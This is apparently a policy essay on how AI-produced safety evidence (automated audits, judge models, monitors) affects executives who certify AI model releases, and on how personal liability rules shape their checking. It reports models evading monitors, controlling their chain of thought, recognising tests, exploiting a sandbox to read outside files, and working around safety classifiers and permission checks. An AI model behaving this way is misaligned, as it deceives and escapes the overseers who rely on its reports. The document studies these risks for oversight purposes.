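| OpenAI policy (April 2025) | Chief executive or designate | Final decision on deployment | No personal legal penalty | Voluntary |
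| Google DeepMind policy | A governance body | The safety case is adequate | No personal legal penalty | Voluntary |
| Microsoft policy (2025) | Executive officers or delegates | Decision on deployment | No personal legal penalty | Voluntary |

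## What changes when the safety evidence comes from AI systems?

Executives who approve releases at the largest AI companies rely on files that other people prepare, and AI systems now do much of the work that goes into those files. People still write the safety argument and decide whether to release the model. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026, is a useful example because Anthropic has published a fair amount about how it tests its models.

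### From raw tests to the executive's desk

Benzinga (2026), citing Anthropic's August Risk Report, reported that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that the company adds to its production systems. The figure is not specific to safety tests, but Claude probably writes some of the code for those too.

Anthropic then runs an "automated behavioural audit", its most comprehensive test of whether a model behaves as intended. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the audit puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of the method, describes 2,300 sessions that start from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. In each session, an "investigator" model plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. It can also change the tested model's instructions, write the beginning of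 its answer, or rewind the conversation and try something else. A separate judge model scores the behaviour on roughly 30 scales covering honesty, safety and other qualities.

AI systems also search transcripts for misbehaviour. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of a check on that earlier model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 1,000 sampled transcripts, and a researcher reviewed only the ones it flagged. This saved the researcher time, but if Sonnet wrongly passed a transcript, no person reviewed it.

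People turn the results into an argument. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight main claims to argue that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Part of the third claim is that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely "given our alignment assessment", and Anthropic's alignment assessments include the automated audit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 keeps the August report's overall risk rating of "low". That report covers events only up to 15 July, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, so the rating for Opus 5.5 also depends on newer tests of that model. The rating in the file that reaches the chief executive rests partly on thousands of conversations between AI systems.

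An AI system may also review the draft system card. Before Anthropic published its 232-page system card for Claude Opus 4.7 in April, Claude Mythos Preview reviewed a near-final version of the alignment section. It flagged time pressure and thinner evidence, according to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. Mowshowitz reports that the human critics for Opus 4.6 were Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team.

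### How much the developers disclose

Anthropic is fairly open about its use of AI. It discloses the AI investigator, judge and reviewer, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 has a section on the audit's potential blind spots. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of that model in-house. In one of them, a version of the model without safety training scored high enough at running covert influence campaigns to reach one of the company's warning thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the campaigns targeted simulated people.

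OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra gives less detail. OpenAI used automated attackers to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. It also ran Astra in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview does not specify whether people or AI systems raised the flags, although people could hardly have reviewed that many tasks. It also omits how many verdicts a person checked and how often that person disagreed, which an executive would want to know before relying on the result.

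Flags would fall by half if Astra misbehaved half as often, but they would also fall if the monitoring missed more. The second possibility matters because OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before answering) and less likely to put incriminating information there. OpenAI replies that Astra evaded its monitors mostly in tests that instructed it to do so, and that Astra's results on other alignment tests also improved. That is reasonable, but it requires the executive to weigh several AI-produced results against each other.

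The safety evidence can also change after release. On 22 September, 19 days after Astra's launch, OpenAI (2026) corrected the results of a misconfigured health evaluation in the full system card and noted that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations. An executive who had certified the original card would have vouched for figures that the company later replaced.

### When the argument is an AI adviser's word

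Safety cases come from older safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Readers are normally supposed to be able to follow the argument. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues describe a "deference argument", which would still work if people could no longer follow the safety reasoning themselves. Its claim is that credible AI advisers assert that the system is safe enough.

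Before using safety evidence from AI advisers, a developer would have to establish that the advisers can judge safety at least as reliably as the human decision-makers. The developer would also have to establish that the advisers can be trusted to consistently give judgements of that quality when they are able to.

A chief executive has serious reasons to defer to AI advisers. Making extremely powerful AI systems safe may be very difficult, and developers may need AI systems to do most of that work. If the advisers are better judges than she is, overruling them will make releases more dangerous.

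Clymer and colleagues think the first condition should be easy to verify by watching how the advisers behave. The advisers would have to demonstrate expertise in machine learning and AI safety, superb judgement, and good calibration, meaning that things they call 90 per cent likely happen about 90 per cent of the time. Calling this easy seems optimistic, because testing an adviser requires questions with known answers. Many such questions exist about computer code, but very few exist about whether a new model will cause a catastrophe.

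Even a perfect record proves less than one might expect. An adviser that gets each verdict wrong with probability p will get n independent verdicts right in a row with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an AI system has an error rate of p, the probability that n independent verdicts are all correct falls to 5 per cent when p is roughly 3/n. After 300 verdicts, all correct, the developer still could not confidently rule out an error rate of 1 per cent. That rate might be fine for finding bugs, but it is high for a decision that could kill many people.

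The second condition is harder, because an adviser could know the right answer and withhold it. The developer therefore needs evidence about the adviser's alignment, and AI systems now produce much of that evidence too. If the developer relies on a second AI system to assess the first, it also needs evidence about the second system's alignment. At some point the developer needs evidence that people can judge for themselves.

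Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI bases a release solely on an AI system's advice. But a developer defers to a judge model on a small question whenever it accepts the model's score without checking it, and a release file contains thousands of such scores. An executive who signs the file is partly certifying that the judge model is trustworthy, much as Carlos Abarca vouched for TSB's supplier.

### Nobody liable underneath

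An AI grader cannot take the place of a sub-certifier. If it marks a dangerous answer as harmless, no regulator can fine it or ban it from the industry. Nor can it plead guilty and testify against the chief executive, as HealthSouth's finance chiefs did. (The grader's logs may be more reliable than a finance chief's memory, but they record only what the grader did, and not what the executive knew.)

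The engineer who ran the grader could certify that she used the right version, and state how many of its marks she checked by hand and how many were wrong. She could not honestly certify that it scored all 2,300 sessions correctly. The chief executive would have her signature for the method, but no one would have vouched for the finding. A guaranty from the grader's supplier, like the one that could protect a seller in *Dotterweich*, would not help much when the company built the grader itself.

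This loss is easy to exaggerate, because the legal threat to subordinates was already weak. Sub-certification probably did more good by prompting people to mention their doubts than by exposing them to that threat.

AI reviewers can also raise doubts, as Claude Mythos Preview did about the Opus 4.7 draft, and they don't risk a promotion by doing so. But the company that wants to release the model also trained the reviewer. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its other recent models. It complied more often than they did with instructions to assert something it knew to be false, provided it judged the harm to be low. This is a concern if such a model reviews its maker's safety file.

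### Explanations that may not explain

An executive can ask an AI grader why it judged a model safe, just as they could ask a human analyst, but the reasons the grader gives may not describe how it reached the verdict. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

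METR (2025) found more encouraging results when it gave models clues and checked whether their reasoning revealed that they had used them. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to tell. Written reasoning therefore seems most informative when the problem is too hard to solve without it. A grader may not need written reasoning to mark a short answer as harmless, so its explanation of a routine mark deserves less trust than its reasoning on a difficult one. These results come from 2025 models, and newer models seem to have more control over what they write.

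An executive can't directly observe the reasoning of a human analyst any more than that of an AI system. But she can ask the analyst what would change the analyst's mind, and remember the answer the next time they disagree.

### One flaw in several checkers

A file looks stronger when an investigator, a judge and a reviewer have all failed to find a problem, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they would all miss the same things.

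Suppose that three AI checkers each miss 10 per cent of faults. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.1 per cent, or one fault in a thousand. Now suppose that half of each checker's misses are faults that no model in the family can recognise. The share of faults that gets past all of them is

c + (1 − c)qᵏ

where c is the share that none of them can recognise (here 5 per cent), q is the chance that a single checker misses any other fault (about 5.3 per cent), and k is the number of checkers. With three checkers this comes to just over 5 per cent, or one fault in twenty. Adding more checkers from the same family would barely reduce it.

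Nobody knows the value of c. Anthropic has measured a related bias by testing whether Claude models score a transcript more generously when told that Claude wrote it. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 added less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, while the older Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. The newer models' results are reassuring about favouritism, but they don't show whether the judge and the tested model share a blind spot. A judge with the same blind spot would miss the problem whoever it thought had written the transcript.

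Checks by another company's AI should help. In 2025 Anthropic ran its auditing agent on OpenAI's models as well as its own, and found none of them egregiously misaligned. A developer could similarly have a competitor's model grade its tests, although models trained on much of the same internet text may still share some mistakes. Outside human testers also help. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox (the sealed test environment) to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

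Even accurate, independent graders can score only the behaviour they see, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently after release. Anthropic reports that its recent models often recognise tests, though they don't always put this into words.

### More than a person can read

One person spending ten minutes on each would need nearly ten working weeks to read 2,300 audit sessions, and about four and a half years to read OpenAI's 54,000 Codex tasks. The documents that summarize this material are also long. Anthropic published the 186-page August Risk Report and two new system cards within six weeks. A chief executive could perhaps read all the documents, but only a small sample of the evidence behind them.

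The same numbers are the best argument for letting AI systems do the checking. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rarely launching other agents with their permission checks switched off. These cases occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored completions, so a person reading at random would have to read more than 10,000, on average, to find one. Without automated monitoring, the executive would probably never have heard about this behaviour, and her file would have made the model look safer.

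There is less evidence on how accurate the checkers are. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) quotes Carl Bennett, the chief information officer of Deloitte Consulting, as saying that Opus 5.5 on its lowest effort setting caught 72 per cent of the known bugs in the firm's code reviews, while Opus 5 on a high setting caught 56 per cent, with more false alarms. These figures come from a customer and include none for human reviewers. If they are roughly right, these systems are improving fast, but the better one still missed more than a quarter of the bugs. Accuracy at grading safety tests could also be quite different, because bugs in ordinary code are easier to define than deception or bad judgement in a conversation.

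Developers can also rerun automated checks whenever they want. After publishing the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic improved its system for detecting unintended solutions to benchmark problems, found 11 more such solutions, and reran the affected problems. OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they no longer worked. A human team would need weeks to repeat work on this scale and might do it differently each time.

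But rerunning a flawed grader mostly repeats its mistakes, and people have to suspect a problem before they go back and check. A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers. The company could have checked the classifier at any time during that period.

### Executives can't fully check people either

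It would be unfair to reject AI-produced evidence just because the signer has to take much of it on trust. Signers already rely on human work that they cannot check or do not check. A chief executive who relies on a toxicologist cannot redo the toxicology, John Park could not inspect 16 warehouses himself, and the bank directors at TSB did not test their supplier's software. Human evidence can also be inadequate, as METR found with an argument that people wrote for Anthropic's February Risk Report.

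An executive usually decides whether to trust an expert by looking at her qualifications, record and reasons to be honest, and by asking somebody independent. AI graders are easier to test than human experts, because a developer can give a grader thousands of cases with known answers and measure how often it is wrong. Senior scientists would not agree to such a test. However, the results apply only to the model tested, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 only three weeks apart. An executive may therefore have to rely on a grader with a record of less than three weeks, where a human expert might have one of twenty years.

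Independent opinion is also harder to get than it sounds. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to test Opus 5.5 before its release. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August Risk Report but had not when Mowshowitz wrote about the report.

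METR's work on Opus 5.5 mainly examined whether the model would greatly speed up AI research. It did not assess the model's alignment, for which Anthropic relies on the automated audit. METR has reviewed this kind of argument before. In February it read the unredacted report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, and concluded in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the report generally represented the evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. A similar review would give the signer of an AI-produced file a judgement the file lacks, from people who did not build the model and whose grader did not mark the tests.

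## When does the threat of a penalty give a signer reason to check?

An executive can usually get a second opinion on an AI-produced file, but a review takes time and may delay the release, and she can often sign without one. A personal penalty gives her a reason to check only if checking lowers her expected punishment enough to outweigh the time and delay. Simple arithmetic shows that this depends heavily on the state of mind the rule requires for punishment, and that a rule which gets executives to check may not get them to check well.

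### What a check is worth to the signer

Suppose there is a probability p that the file contains a serious hidden flaw, such as a broken AI grader. A check costs the signer c and, if there is a flaw, finds it with probability d. If she finds a flaw, she does not sign. If she signs a flawed file, she may face a personal sanction, which she would count as a loss of L. The probability of that sanction is s if she never checked, and s′ if she checked and missed the flaw.

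Without a check, her expected penalty is psL. With one, it is p(1 − d)s′L, because she can then face the sanction only if there is a flaw and her check misses it. So checking pays when

pL[s − (1 − d)s′] > c

Suppose that p is 2 per cent, L is $5 million and s is 10 per cent. These figures are illustrative, although $5 million is about what a five-year ban would cost someone who earns $1 million a year. The expected penalty for signing without checking is then $10,000. The table gives the value to the signer of a good check, which finds 60 per cent of flaws, and a poor one, which finds 10 per cent.

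| Standard | Chance of sanction, unchecked (s) | Chance of sanction after a missed flaw (s′) | Value of a good check | Value of a poor check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable steps | 10% | 2% | $9,200 | $8,200 |
| Strict liability | 10% | 10% | $6,000 | $1,000 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

Under a pure knowledge standard, the check is worth nothing to her, because nobody can punish her for a flaw she did not know about. It could even leave her slightly worse off, because an ambiguous result leaves emails that a prosecutor might later present as proof that she knew. If that creates a 1 per cent chance of the sanction when she misses a flaw, a good check adds $400 to her expected penalty.

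Companies can face the same problem. A company that is liable for its employees' crimes may avoid monitoring them, because what it learns could help a prosecutor convict it. Kraakman (1998) credits this point to the law professor Jennifer Arlen in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, a survey of the economics of company liability. Hamdani and Klement similarly argue that very harsh penalties on professional firms, such as the one that destroyed Arthur Andersen, might discourage them from looking for misconduct.

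### Credit for checks that find little

The reasonable-steps standard gives the signer the strongest reason to carry out some kind of check, but not necessarily a good one. A good check is worth $9,200 to her, and one that finds only one flaw in ten is still worth $8,200, because most of the value comes from being able to show that she checked. If the poor check costs her over $1,000 less than the good one, she will choose the poor one and document it carefully.

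Under strict liability she gains only by finding flaws, so the good check is worth $5,000 more to her than the poor one. But she may have no good check available. An executive with one afternoon to read a long summary might catch very little however hard she tries, and she may reasonably decide that $1,000 isn't worth the effort.

The difference in value between a good check and a poor one is

pLs′(d₁ − d₂)

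where d₁ and d₂ are their chances of finding the flaw. The expression does not contain s. So if a regulator becomes more likely to punish people who never checked, signers have more reason to check but no more reason to check well. What makes quality matter to them is the risk that remains after a check has missed something.

A regulator can avoid this by giving no credit for poor checks. If a signer who did a poor check faced the same 10 per cent risk as one who did nothing, the poor check would again be worth $1,000, while the good one would still be worth $9,200. The PRA did roughly this to Carlos Abarca at TSB when it held that his supplier's letter was not enough. But the PRA knew what proper oversight of an IT supplier looks like. A regulator may know little about which ways of checking an AI grader work, and may have to count meetings and signatures instead.

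Another approach is to keep some liability even for people who are careful. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, compared ways of making companies police their own staff. One option, as Kraakman describes it, punishes companies that fail to monitor but keeps some strict liability for those that do monitor. The same idea can apply to a signer. If s′ were 5 per cent, the good check would be worth $8,000 to her and the poor one $5,500, so she would have plenty of reason to check and more reason to check properly. The Sarbanes-Oxley clawback is somewhat similar, because it can cost an executive her bonus even if she did nothing wrong.

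### When finding a flaw costs money

So far the signer has lost nothing by refusing to sign. In practice a delayed launch might cost her a bonus, some of the value of her shares, or her standing with the board. If D is her personal loss from a delay, the value of a check falls by pdD, since she delays only when there is a flaw and she finds it. With D at $300,000, the figures become:

| Standard | Good check | Poor check |
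|---|---|---|
| Reasonable steps | $5,600 | $7,600 |
| Strict liability | $2,400 | $400 |
| Knowledge | −$3,600 | −$600 |

Under the reasonable-steps standard, the poor check is now worth $2,000 more to her than the good one, because it gives her nearly the same legal protection and is less likely to find anything that would delay the launch.

Better detection helps her only when s′L is greater than D. With these figures, s′L is $100,000 under reasonable steps and $500,000 under strict liability. A founder with a $1 billion stake would lose $1 million if a delay reduced the company's value by 0.1 per cent. That is more than either amount, so better detection would not help her.

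This calculation makes executives look worse than they are. The founder's stake would also lose value if a flawed model caused a disaster, and most people don't want to release something dangerous. The calculation leaves those motives out because they exist without any law, and it is meant to isolate what the penalty adds. Few executives do sums like these, so experiments are a better guide to how people respond to being held accountable.

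### Wilful blindness

Under a knowledge standard, a signer who doesn't know about a problem can escape the penalty. Courts have partly closed this gap with the doctrine of wilful blindness, which allows them to treat a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as having known it.

The U.S. Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011, reproduced on FindLaw). SEB, a French company, had patented a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, wanted to supply a similar one to an American retailer. It bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no U.S. patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. He missed SEB's patent and wrote a letter saying he had found no infringement.

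The Court held that inducing others to infringe a patent requires knowledge, but that a jury could find that Pentalpha had blinded itself. The test has two parts:

1. the defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists;
2. the defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

The justices wanted willful blindness to be narrower than recklessness, where someone knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and negligence, where they should have known of one but did not. They rejected the lower court's test of "deliberate indifference to a known risk" because it required neither a high probability nor an active effort to avoid the truth.

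The case was civil, but the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the standard could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. Section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley creates such a crime. A California perjury case would depend on how the state's courts treat deliberate ignorance.

The doctrine would apply to an executive who strongly suspects that an AI grader is broken and tells her engineers not to send her the results of a recheck. It could also apply to one who copies Pentalpha's method by hiring an outside reviewer and withholding the failed test that prompted her to hire him. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of a flaw, and the doctrine raises her chance of punishment from zero to 10 per cent if the file is flawed. Signing without a check would then carry an expected penalty of $350,000, which would deter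 most people.

Wilful blindness requires a signer to believe that a flaw is highly probable and to act deliberately to avoid confirming it. An executive who thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of a flaw doesn't meet the first condition, and if she simply never gets round to asking, she doesn't meet the second. The doctrine therefore helps with signers who already suspect a flaw. It does very little about those who trust a file that shows no problems, and AI systems can produce such files.

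### Why punish the employee as well as the company?

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes already has a reason to discipline careless managers. The standard economic argument for the state to punish them too is that a company often cannot punish an employee severely enough (Polinsky and Shavell 1993, *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*).

In their example, an accident would cause $500,000 of harm. An employee who takes care, at a personal cost of $2,000, reduces its probability from 4 per cent to 1 per cent, which cuts the expected harm by $15,000. He will take the job only if it leaves him at least $30,000 better off. The worst the company can do to him after an accident is withhold his pay. It would therefore offer him $32,323 if there is no accident, which leaves him with $30,000 on average after he has paid for taking care. But he would average $31,030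 by being careless, because he would keep the $2,000 and still be paid 96 per cent of the time, so he doesn't take care.

Now let the state fine him $100,000 after an accident. The company has to raise his pay to $33,333 to cover the risk, but being careless now leaves him with only $28,000 on average, so he takes care. The company benefits as well. Its costs fall from $50,000 to $38,000, because it saves much more on accidents than it spends on the higher pay. (Polinsky and Shavell would reduce the company's own liability by the amount of the fine, to stop it paying for more than the harm.)

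They also argue that companies should be strictly liable but that employees should face penalties only for negligence. An employee who can avoid all punishment by meeting the required standard has a stronger reason to meet it than one who stays liable however careful he is. Likewise, in the first table, the good check is worth $9,200 under reasonable steps and $6,000 under strict liability.

They assume that a court can observe how much care the employee took, and that taking care reduces the risk. Both assumptions are reasonable for a bus driver, one of their examples, but much less so for an executive who reads an AI-written safety case.

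The gap between private and public stakes is also much larger in AI. Imagine that a missed flaw leads to $500 million of damage one time in ten. A check that finds 60 per cent of flaws would then prevent $600,000 of expected damage, but the signer would give up at most $9,200 of her own time and money to do it. At $2,000 an hour, that is about four and a half hours. (The company pays for the engineers and outside reviewers, which is fortunate, because the penalty alone would not persuade her to.)

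An executive who must certify a release partly resembles what lawyers call a gatekeeper. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asks when the law should penalise people who did not commit misconduct or profit most from it but could have prevented it. The classic examples are accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. A gatekeeper's power comes from being able to withhold something, in this case a signature. In his later survey, Kraakman notes that gatekeeping works less well when wrongdoers can easily go round an honest gatekeeper. The drafts of SB 1047 accepted a signature from the chief technology officer or anybody more senior, so if the chief technology officer had refused, the chief executive could have signed instead. The chief executive would at least have known about the refusal, which would have made it harder to claim ignorance later.

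### Who really pays

These figures apply only if the signer pays the penalty herself, and often she would not. Companies commonly promise to reimburse their executives' legal costs and sometimes their fines, which is called indemnification, and they buy directors' and officers' insurance to cover much of the rest. Kraakman writes that well-funded companies "invariably" protect their managers in one of these ways. He concludes that suing managers for ordinary corporate harms mainly helps victims when the company cannot pay, but the leading AI developers can pay for a great deal.

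If insurance or the company covers 90 per cent of L, every figure in the first table falls by 90 per cent. The good check under reasonable steps is then worth $920.

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets a company reimburse an officer who acted in good faith and reasonably believed she was serving its interests. That condition excludes most liars, but an honest executive who signed without checking may well meet it. The rule therefore tends to protect the executives whom a reasonable-steps standard is meant to push to check.

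Regulators can block some of this. The FCA forbids firms from paying or insuring against the fines it imposes on their staff, and the SEC usually makes defendants who settle promise not to recover their penalties from anyone else. But companies and insurers routinely pay legal costs. Nobody else can serve an executive's prison sentence or ban, which is a good reason to prefer these penalties to fines if the aim is to influence a rich person.

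Unlike indemnity, higher pay for a risky job leaves the employee with a financial reason to avoid a fine. The employee in Polinsky and Shavell's example gets his extra pay whenever there is no accident, so he still loses $100,000 if he is fined. With indemnity he would lose nothing. Polinsky and Shavell would still allow insurance and indemnity, provided that the employee and the company together are liable for the full harm, because whoever pays for the cover then has to weigh it against the extra accidents. The harm from a catastrophe could easily exceed what an AI developer owns. This condition would then fail, and the argument for allowing the cover would be weaker.

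Even uninsured penalties can be small. Abarca's fine was about a tenth of his annual pay from TSB, or roughly $100,000. With L at that level, the good check under reasonable steps is worth $184. The fine probably mattered less to him than the regulator's public finding, which can do lasting damage to a career, and L should include that damage. But a founder who never needs another job has less to fear from such a finding. Polinsky and Shavell's 1993 assumption that even chief executives were unlikely to be worth several million dollars, except perhaps at very large corporations, is now out of date.

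### Blaming the nearest person

A penalty can also fall on someone who had little power to prevent the harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, the part that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary of her work by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

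At an AI company, the nearest human might be the head of safety or an engineer who approved a grader's output. Punishing that person might satisfy the public but would do little for deterrence. In the model, a signer who finds a flaw can stop the release by refusing to sign. If her superiors can overrule her, a check may protect her but will not protect anyone else. The *Park* doctrine and the Senior Managers Regime both deal with this by requiring that the defendant had authority over the failure, or at least responsibility for the area where it happened.

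Some people saw a similar unfairness in the SEC's case against Timothy Brown, the chief information security officer of the software company SolarWinds. Hackers, probably working for Russia, had inserted malicious code into the company's Orion software, which gave them access to some customers' networks. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. It did not sue the executives who had certified the company's filings. The case was the agency's first of its kind against a computer security executive, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC to Drop Controversial SolarWinds Cyberattack Lawsuit*, and it drew criticism from Wall Street and elsewhere.

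The judge threw out most of the case in July 2024. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC’s Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds* reports that the dismissed claims included every one based on the sub-certifications Brown had signed for the senior managers responsible for those filings. The judge had found that the filings' warnings about cyber risk were not misleading, so he considered the claims about the sub-certifications "logically unsustainable". But he allowed a fraud claim over a statement on the company's website that praised its password policy and access controls. The SEC alleged that Brown had approved the statement knowing it was wrong, and the judge thought that, on the alleged facts, Brown "at a minimum should have known".

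Brown is therefore an imperfect example of a scapegoat. The surviving claim concerned something he had allegedly approved himself in his own field, and no court decided whether he had done so dishonestly. The two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had settled in principle. But in November the SEC dropped the whole case permanently, according to its *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025). The SEC said only that it was exercising its discretion and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the SEC did not explain in the dismissal what had changed.

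He had been a defendant for just over two years by then. If a technical expert can go through that while the executives above her do not, she has good reason to protect herself, and the easiest way to do that may be to write less down. The chief executive would then receive a file that records fewer doubts.

### Would anyone competent agree to sign?

The main objection to personal liability is that it makes people too cautious. Able candidates might turn down the job, or take it and refuse to approve anything. Polinsky and Shavell partly agree, saying that if courts sometimes punish careful people by mistake, employees may take more care than is useful or avoid worthwhile activities, especially if they dislike risk. Kraakman cites a related argument by Bruce Chapman that making the company liable instead of its managers protects the company from managers who comply too much.

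How far this applies depends on what a refusal costs the signer. If she has no time to check, she does better by refusing when

p > D / (sL)

An executive who loses $300,000 from a delay would refuse to sign only if she thought the chance of a flaw was above 60 per cent. A compliance officer who loses $5,000 would refuse at anything above 1 per cent, so he would block the file in the original example. Excessive refusal is therefore a real danger if the law makes a compliance officer sign, but fairly unlikely if it makes a founder sign.

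After a good check that finds nothing, the signer still faces expected penalties from an undetected flaw of $800 under a reasonable-steps standard and $4,000 under strict liability. Under the reasonable-steps standard, the compliance officer could sensibly check and then sign if the check cost her less than about $4,100. Under strict liability, she would refuse to sign unless it cost less than about $900.

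There is some evidence that personal exposure makes people more cautious. British audit partners charged higher fees once they had to sign by name, as Polinsky and Shavell would predict. They also expressed more reservations about accounts, which could reflect self-protection as well as better auditing.

Executives signed their companies' financial reports despite the threat of prison under Sarbanes-Oxley, and public companies have continued to fill the chief executive and finance chief posts. This is decent evidence against the prediction that nobody will sign. It is weaker evidence about AI, because accountants largely agree on how to check a set of accounts, and because section 906 of the act punishes only executives who knowingly certify a noncompliant report, so honest executives have little reason to fear it.

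It also doesn't show who turned the job down. People who take the risk of a flaw seriously are the most likely to decline. A candidate who thinks the chance of a flaw is 0.1 per cent instead of 2 per cent will see little danger in signing, and by her estimate the good check under reasonable steps is worth only $460. If liability discourages only the worried candidate, the company may end up with a signer who checks less.

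## Do people check automated output more carefully when they are held accountable?

Accountability sometimes makes people check automated output more carefully. In laboratory experiments, students who expected to answer for their accuracy made fewer of the mistakes that come from trusting an automated aid. But a study of pilots and another of doctors found no clear benefit from simply making them responsible. The effect depends largely on what people are accountable for and whether they can check the machine against something more reliable.

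The older experiments studied automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it adequately. They used cockpit-style aids that displayed warnings and instructions, not language models.

### Students in a simulated cockpit

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights on a computer. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while responding to gauges and markers on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced each event and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map never were.

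The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. Psychologists call such a miss an omission error. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and obeying one was a commission error. Students obeyed an average of 3.92 of them, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six.

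Students with the aid still did better overall, getting about 89 out of 100 events right, compared with about 84 for those without it. Relying on the aid was therefore sensible on the whole. The harm was concentrated in its rare failures, which are also the cases where a company would want a human signer.

In 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used a similar task to test whether accountability reduced these errors. They told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied which part. Students who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. They could only have avoided the wrong instructions by looking at the other instruments, so they presumably checked more.

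This is the best experimental support for the idea that a penalty makes signers check more carefully. It also suggests that the wording of a certification matters, since people seem to focus on whatever they will have to answer for. An officer who certifies that her company followed its testing procedure has more reason to ask about the procedure than about whether the results are right.

A smaller experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), found something similar. In a simulated combat task, 52 undergraduates had to tell friends from enemies with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but there was no such difference among those held accountable. The accountable students seem to have compensated for the worse aid, but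 each group had only about 13 students, so the result needs repeating.

In both experiments, the students could check the aid against other information. Skitka's students also knew that their gauges were infallible. An executive who doubts an AI grader has no infallible check, because a hand-checked sample or an outside review could also be wrong.

### Pilots who felt accountable

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots of highly automated aircraft on simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed or misled them. Holding some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect.

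The researchers then compared pilots by how accountable they reported feeling, regardless of their assigned group. Those who felt accountable for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation were significantly more likely to double-check it against other cues, and they made fewer errors. This is a correlation, since the experimenters had not caused the pilots to check more.

Feeling accountable may make pilots check more carefully, but the researchers found this link only after their main prediction had failed, and there are other explanations. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, whatever anybody tells them. Pilots who had just checked carefully may also have been more willing to say that they felt accountable. If conscientiousness explains the link, a company would gain more by choosing a conscientious signer than by threatening the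 signer with a penalty.

Professional pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives and risk their own lives and licences, so expecting to explain themselves to a researcher may have added very little incentive to check. The threat of a fine may likewise not make chief executives check more carefully if they already worry a lot about a catastrophe, though it might if they have never worried about one.

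When the pilots described how they had made their decisions, they also tended to "remember" cues that had not been there. This is a problem for laws that have signers describe their own checking, as the July draft of SB 1047 did. An officer will remember whether she opened a report, but months later she could easily be wrong about whether she had looked at the evidence for a particular claim or only read the claim.

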